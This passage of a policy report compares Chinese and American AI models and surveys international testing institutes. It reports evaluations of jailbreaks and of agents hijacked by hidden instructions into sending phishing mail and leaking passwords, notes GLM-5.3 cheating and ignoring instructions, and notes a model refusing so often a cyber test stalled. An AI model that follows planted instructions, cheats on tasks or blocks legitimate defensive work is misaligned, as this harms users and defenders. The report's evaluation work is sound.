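Huawei's share of the world market, even counting its sales in China, is well below the 10 per cent that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger thought enough to blunt a dominant power's pressure. Epoch AI worked out an optimistic case in which China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei's output that year would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, and Nvidia will have grown by 2030. American leverage over anyone who wants a large, modern data centre should therefore last for several more years.

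### How far Chinese models trail American ones

CAISI, the American testing body that NIST, its parent agency, has lately begun to call CAISSI, compares models much as examiners compare students. It sets them all the same tasks, then fits an ability score θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each task, so that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) scales its scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In spring 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, a score of 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the gap at eight months.

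CAISI repeated the exercise for a newer open-weight model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute compared both models with American ones on cyberattack tasks in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Similar American model | Gap |
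|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

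The British institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open models released between January and September 2025, so Chinese developers were catching up. But the best closed American models improved sharply in April 2026, and the next Chinese model tested, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did much worse. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests, one of which required models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76 per cent for the top American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

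The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders or alarms. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network without help once someone had given it a way in.

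Developers and private testers report smaller gaps. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models on their tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In October, Kimi K3 came third in a new test of 48-hour machine learning research projects, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at about a quarter of Fable's cost, according to TMTPost's *全球RSI最新榜单*. The government figures are probably the more reliable guide to general ability. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included some it has never published, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers to those.

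Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). Buyers should therefore treat every figure in the table as provisional, since a single release can make it outdated.

### Counting the users

Nobody knows how many people use an open-weight model, because its developer can't track copies after people download them. The available measures all leave out much of this use, and the best ones date from 2025, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released.

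Downloads are the simplest measure of adoption. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. But one company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated system may download the same file every night. Downloads also vary greatly between Chinese models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. By those ratios, gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the most famous Chinese model.

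Paid traffic gives a better idea of use. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of competing models. The share going to Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13 per cent over the year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who are more likely than other users to compare models, and the data exclude anyone who runs a model on their own machines or buys directly from its maker.

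Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) used data from the company's own products to estimate DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. These estimates cover only one Chinese company and miss models running inside other firms' products.

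### Would customers have switched anyway?

The OpenRouter figures are the best evidence that Chinese models can win without help from export controls. Its customers could use both American and Chinese models through the same account, and almost half of its revenue came from North America, where no American restriction applied. Africa is further evidence, since the American government did not stop Africans from using American models in 2025.

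Restrictions do seem to matter where they are severe. DeepSeek's shares outside China are highest in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where leading American AI companies do not offer their services because of sanctions or company policy. These countries are also on good terms with Beijing, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison suggests that many users turn to Chinese models when their country is cut off from American ones, and that a good many will use Chinese models even where American ones are available.

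The June 2026 order to Anthropic is a poor natural experiment for testing whether restrictions drive users to open models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that such restrictions make open models more attractive, and says that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restrictions. CAISI dates the open-weight release to 16 June, four days after the order. Either way, Z.ai had trained the model before the order. Any rise in GLM-5.2's use that month could have come from the order, or from GLM-5.2 being the best open-weight model yet at as little as a quarter of the cost of its American rivals.

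Low prices are an obvious attraction of Chinese models, although how much customers save depends on the comparison. The British institute calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A CNAS report found Chinese models on OpenRouter up to 17 times cheaper than American equivalents, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The advantage shrinks against small American models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with the similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

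Open weights also protect customers from political decisions, because nobody can withdraw a model that a buyer has already downloaded. The acceptance model therefore deducts nothing for r, the chance of losing access. Suppose an American model is worth 100 to a company that sees a 25 per cent chance of losing access, and that losing it would cost the company 100. The company should value the model at 75 and prefer a free open-weight model worth 80. Unpredictable American policy therefore helps open-weight models, including American ones such as gpt-oss, even when a closed American model is clearly better.

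Language coverage can also be a reason to choose a Chinese model. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, which covers more than 100 languages. This was a year before the American restrictions on Singapore's chips.

Export controls may still have contributed indirectly. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, argues that a chip shortage pushed Chinese laboratories to make their models more efficient and probably encouraged many of the innovations they shared openly. The timing fits, but the article shows only a correlation. Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to publish their weights, since foreign customers who hesitate to send data to a server in China can run a downloaded model themselves.

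### What a switch costs in safety

In its first large comparison, in September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email) by feeding them hostile instructions. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those based on the best American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

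GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI hid hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents the model was working with, and even the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks never hijacked it. The model was more vulnerable than closed American models to attacks that an automated system tailored to it. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber questions, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks.

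But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step, with no openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyberattack or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, which would also hinder defenders with legitimate reasons to ask.

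Other Chinese models put up little more resistance. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but the British testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. The security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 carried out successful multi-stage attacks and sometimes ignored its instructions and cheated to get the right answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

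Chinese models can also be politically biased, and the bias depends on the language. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did in the 2025 tests. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Much of the loss of safety comes from using open models, whatever country they come from. A company can't apply the filters and monitoring it runs on its own servers to a downloaded copy, and the copy's owner can remove the refusals that the model learned in training. A hospital that switched from a hosted American model to a downloaded American one would lose most of the same protections as one that switched to a downloaded Chinese model. If it used Z.ai's online service, Z.ai's filters would still apply, but the hospital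 would have to send its data to a Chinese company.

### Are the American tests fair?

The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan orders CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish what it finds, so Chinese weaknesses are likely to get more publicity than American ones. Outsiders cannot repeat several key tests, including the hijacking test and the cyber and biology questions, because CAISI keeps them private.

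The design of the safety comparison also favours American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, and ran the Chinese model on CAISI's own servers without Z.ai's filters. This fairly reflects what someone could obtain to misuse, but it is weak evidence of how carefully Z.ai trained its model compared with Anthropic or OpenAI.

Several of the results are hard to explain as propaganda. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was only four months behind. It also reproduced some of the Chinese developers' published scores to check that it was running their models properly. SaferAI, a non-governmental body, found weaker refusals than CAISI did. Britain and Japan, though American allies, each ran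 their own tests. It therefore seems well established that Chinese open-weight models readily help with cyberattacks, but the exact ratios, such as 94 to 8 per cent, depend on the jailbreak and the models chosen.

### China's own safety rules

Chinese law already requires developers to test models before the public can use them, which no American access rule does. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard, which China has since made a national standard, sets out how to do the assessment. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of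 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones.

The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of personal rights. Its introduction tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the tests it prescribes mostly cover a chatbot's answers. A developer that trains for such a test might well end up with a model that refuses a harmful question but completes the same work when it is presented as a series of technical steps. GLM-5.2 resembles such a model, though nobody has shown that the standard caused its behaviour.

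A country that switches to Chinese models gets the safeguards built into them, but not the protection of these rules. The Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a bank in Brazil that downloads the weights is outside their scope.

China's guidance on more extreme dangers is voluntary. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and misuse of weapons knowledge. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models for dangers and to be open about their limits. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 with thresholds beyond which a developer should stop. These documents resemble American laboratories' voluntary frameworks and have the same weakness, since each company judges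 its own compliance.

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights, so the screening and monitoring do not cover copies run on private servers.

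Z.ai, which is on the US Entity List, made this decision without any American inducement.

### What compute limits do to Chinese laboratories

American controls also make the Chinese alternative harder to build. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and the replacements depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this memory before controls on it began in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to be gone by the end of this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will probably still be about four years behind in 2030.

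Renting chips abroad was the main legal way around this, and the November 2026 rule narrows it. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The delay may be shorter, because Moonshot has an interest in how officials see the rule, and the rule limits large contracts without ending remote access. If the delay is that long, the gap between Chinese and American models will widen, and access to American models will become more valuable to other countries.

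The record so far gives reason for doubt. The controls had been in force for more than three years when the British institute found the gap on cyber tasks narrowing. The gap might have narrowed faster without them, but Chinese models are still good enough for most customers. Laboratories can also learn from their rivals' models instead of buying chips. Graphistry suggested, without proving it, that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment. Even if Chinese progress slowed, people would still have the models they have already downloaded.

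### Chinese models on American chips

A buyer can run Chinese models on American chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300, and any data centre with such chips can do the same. An operator in the Gulf could therefore keep its Nvidia chips and sell access to a Chinese model that helps write attack code for anyone who asks.

The United States could influence how that model is used through its control over chips, though not through its control over models. BIS could require operators that offer a powerful open-weight model, whoever made it, to add filters and test them. This would restore some of the protection lost when developers publish weights, and operators would have reason to comply as long as they could not replace their American chips with Huawei's. The rule would not affect people who run smaller models on their own computers.

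## How AI evaluation practices spread without export controls

If the United States required foreign data centres to test the models they run, the operators would need reliable tests and people who could run them. Nine countries and the European Union have been working together on both since 2024, although no supplier withheld chips or models to make them do it. Their cooperation shows how far testing spreads when countries lose nothing by staying out.

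### The network of government testers

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing AI models in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up their own within about a year. In November 2024 these six formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, the European Union, France and Kenya. In the network's mission statement, the members promised to pursue technical agreement on safety research, testing and guidance, but they took on no legal duties.

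After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its purpose and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement attributes the change to members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new purpose is narrower, since an institute can measure a model's skill at chemistry precisely without judging whether its developer should release it.

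### Three joint tests

Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same questions to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same scores. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

| Test (scores out of 100) | Singapore | Britain | United States |
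|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths problems, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and compared the model's answers to find out why the maths scores differed. They found that their software picked out the final answer in different ways and set different limits on how much text the model could write. After the correction, the scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

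The gap on the reading test came from how the teams instructed the model, rather than from an error. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the text, so testers can see whether a model invents one. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Either approach is reasonable, depending on whether the tester wants to measure a model's best performance or what an ordinary user would get. But if an export licence required a score of 80, the same model would pass when tested in Washington and fail when tested in London or Singapore.

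Every member except the United States took part in the second exercise, which Singapore led. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. On average, human reviewers judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Scores in other languages were mostly a little lower than in English. Both models did worst on the prompts that tried to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

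The institutes also tried a cheaper method, using another AI model to grade the answers. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often misgraded answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. Human reviewers had difficulty too, because the right answer can depend on local law. Canadian reviewers found that a copyright prompt about *The Waste Land* no longer made sense in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016. Two countries can therefore agree on a test and still disagree about which answers are unsafe.

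In July 2025 the same nine members published a test of AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly criminal, some hid a hostile instruction in a file, and others were harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contains a password. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The two models tested passed 46 per cent and 23 per cent of the tasks on average.

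These pass rates probably make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools badly. With 156 tasks in each language, chance could move a score of 46 by about 8 points either way. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team concluded that agents sometimes scored better in Farsi only because they were worse at following the harmful instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve.

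Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the part of the exercise on cyberattacks. Doubling a model's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly raised its success rate. Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A regulator that relied on a faulty test could clear a dangerous model. The American institute did not take part, although the testers used its software for one of the two sets of tasks.

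### What the members agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that the network had agreed on by February 2026. They include deciding what to measure before starting, describing methods so that others can repeat the test, reporting uncertainty, and considering different languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it.

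The network finished its first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. It is for independent evaluators who run automated tests. It does not cover how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's typical behaviour, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. A government that wanted to make chip licences depend on safety tests would need most of what is missing. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

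The guidance builds on a draft by NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, CAISI. NIST (2026) wrote that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. The United States thus spread some of its evaluation methods to nine partners by drafting guidance early, without using its leverage over chips.

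The network cannot enforce its guidance and gives members no right to test a company's model. Britain was coordinating the network in September 2026, when its own institute lost early access to American models at the White House's request.

Members have nevertheless become more active in testing models. 이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that South Korea's institute decided in June 2026 to gradually publish its evaluation results, which it had kept private since opening in November 2024. In October, about thirty researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint workshop, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* that South Korea also hopes to evaluate models as a third country if the United States and China cannot inspect each other's. China might be less willing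 to accept an evaluator from an American-led bloc.

### Market access, company promises and technical standards

The network spreads methods and leaves governments and companies to decide whether to require them. Requirements have spread in three other ways.

| Channel | Who is bound | Who verifies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | The European Commission's AI Office | The Act has let the Commission fine developers since 2 August |
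| Company safety frameworks | The company itself, unless a law makes its promises enforceable | Mostly the company, with outside testers by invitation | Common among leading developers, but uneven in content |
| Technical standards bodies | Nobody, until a law or contract requires the standard | Private certification firms | A management standard is in use, but there is no agreed pass mark for dangerous abilities |

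The EU's AI Act sets conditions that developers must meet to offer AI models in the EU. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to an American or Chinese company as soon as it offers the model in the EU, even if it publishes the weights. The EU's AI Office can demand information and run its own evaluations, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

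The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that gives developers a detailed way to comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NAAIMES notes that the chapter also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which is close to the principles the network agreed on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

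Market access works like conditional supply, except that the buyer sets the terms. A developer complies if European sales are worth more than the cost of testing. Because most developers sell one model worldwide, tests done for the EU also benefit users elsewhere. The EU's leverage has limits too. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of uncertainty about European rules. The American government, which has the most leverage over AI supply, also opposed the code while it was in draft, even though the code was the strongest requirement for safety tests outside China.

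It is too early to know how much testing the Act has added. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The large American signatories were also testing their models before the code existed.

In a company safety framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge of 2024, including G42 and Zhipu, committed to publish one. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found little agreement at the time about what a framework should contain. By 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada. The practice therefore reached companies in countries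 that faced no American demand for testing.

A company can also weaken its own framework. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes this somewhat harder by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, or face fines. More outside checking may also help, although an evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show cannot establish much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that leading companies have committed to giving independent evaluators access to their operations, and examines how to make sure that the results are useful.

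Technical standards spread more slowly. National standards bodies send experts to the joint AI committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote. China, which the bloc excludes, is a full member. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and keeping records of risks. Private firms audit companies against it and issue certificates, which show that a company has a procedure for assessing risks, not that a particular model passed a test. European committees are also writing standards to support the AI Act, but they missed their 2025 deadline, and the standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not general-purpose models.

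Governments can speed up this work through smaller agreements. In June 2026 South Korea signed memoranda on AI standards with Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada, with plans for joint workshops and a published guide, according to Haberler's *Güney Kore, yapay zeka standardizasyonunda işbirliği için 4 ülkeyle mutabakat zaptı imzaladı* (2026).

Export controls have already hindered standards work once. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some American companies limited their participation in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because sharing technical information there might have required a licence. BIS wrote an exemption in 2020 and widened it in 2022. Controls on AI models could cause the same problem for evaluators, who have to exchange details about dangerous abilities to agree on how to test for them.

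### Did the 2025 technology agreements tie exports to testing?

In autumn 2025 the United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each deal covers both American AI exports and cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes, so these deals are the most likely place to find exports exchanged for cooperation.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain lists eight areas of cooperation on AI. The fifth is promoting exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" from both countries. The eighth is the partnership between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which are to work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. The memorandum does not link the two items. It does not offer Britain chips in return for testing, or commit the United States to sharing models if Britain buys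 American.

The agreement is conditional on trade negotiations and takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on a wider economic deal between the two countries. It is not legally binding, commits no money, and lets either side leave. According to press reports, American officials paused it in December 2025 because they were unhappy with the trade talks. Cooperation on testing continued. British testers examined Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, and the two institutes later assessed Kimi K3 together. If testing had been part of an exchange, the pause should have disrupted it.

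Only the White House's summary of the Japanese agreement, in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), seems to link exports and standards. It describes coordinated AI exports and says "this" will strengthen technology protection and refocus the institutes' partnership on measurement and standards. At most, it presents the partnership as a result of cooperation on exports, without making either a condition of the other.

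The South Korean agreement includes more on security. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes the text as non-binding and reports that it covers trusted exports, safety standards and enforcement of protections for computing power. Firstpost's *Trump in Seoul* (2025) reported that the two countries would work together to tighten export controls on AI. Here too, safety standards and export controls are listed separately.

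The White House did not ask for more safety testing in any of the three deals, which is evidence against an unwritten bargain in which partners' active testing institutes would earn goodwill in Washington. Its summaries describe an aim to "refocus" the institutes' partnerships, and the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) names measurement and standards as the first purpose. The network adopted a similar focus a few months later. American preferences probably contributed to that change, though Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025.

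The deals also reflect how the Trump administration prefers to cooperate. In Japan, Michael Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI and said the United States wanted bilateral agreements instead, according to the American Institute of Physics. Such agreements would let the United States set different testing terms for each partner, but a developer that sells everywhere would then face several versions of the same test.

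### Testing came before the bloc

At least seven of the network's ten members also belong to Pax Silica, counting the European Union as one.

| Member of both | Joint tests it helped to run or analyse, 2024–25 | Joined Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore | All three | December 2025 |
| Japan, South Korea and Australia | Languages and agents | December 2025 |
| United States | Maths and reading | December 2025 |
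| European Union | Languages and agents | June 2026 |

All seven cooperated on testing before Pax Silica existed, and all three joint tests were finished by then, so membership of the bloc cannot have caused them. The United States, whose technology gives the bloc its appeal, took part in only the first test. Canada, which had not joined Pax Silica by the summer, worked on the language and agent tests.

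Some members also regulated AI for their own reasons. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, a year before Pax Silica began. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of models trained with the most compute to assess and reduce risks. The law goes further towards a safety standard than anything the bloc has asked of South Korea.

The network's members chose to join it, and most are wealthy countries that can spare researchers. Their cooperation is good evidence that governments that already want testing will share it without being threatened, but weak evidence about governments that see testing as a burden. An export condition would matter most for those governments.

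So far the bloc has not brought new countries into the network either. In July 2026 the network had the same ten members as at its founding, although Pax Silica had by then admitted Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and India, which has its own AI safety institute. The network may not be looking for new members, but Pax Silica's published terms don't encourage countries to apply to join it.
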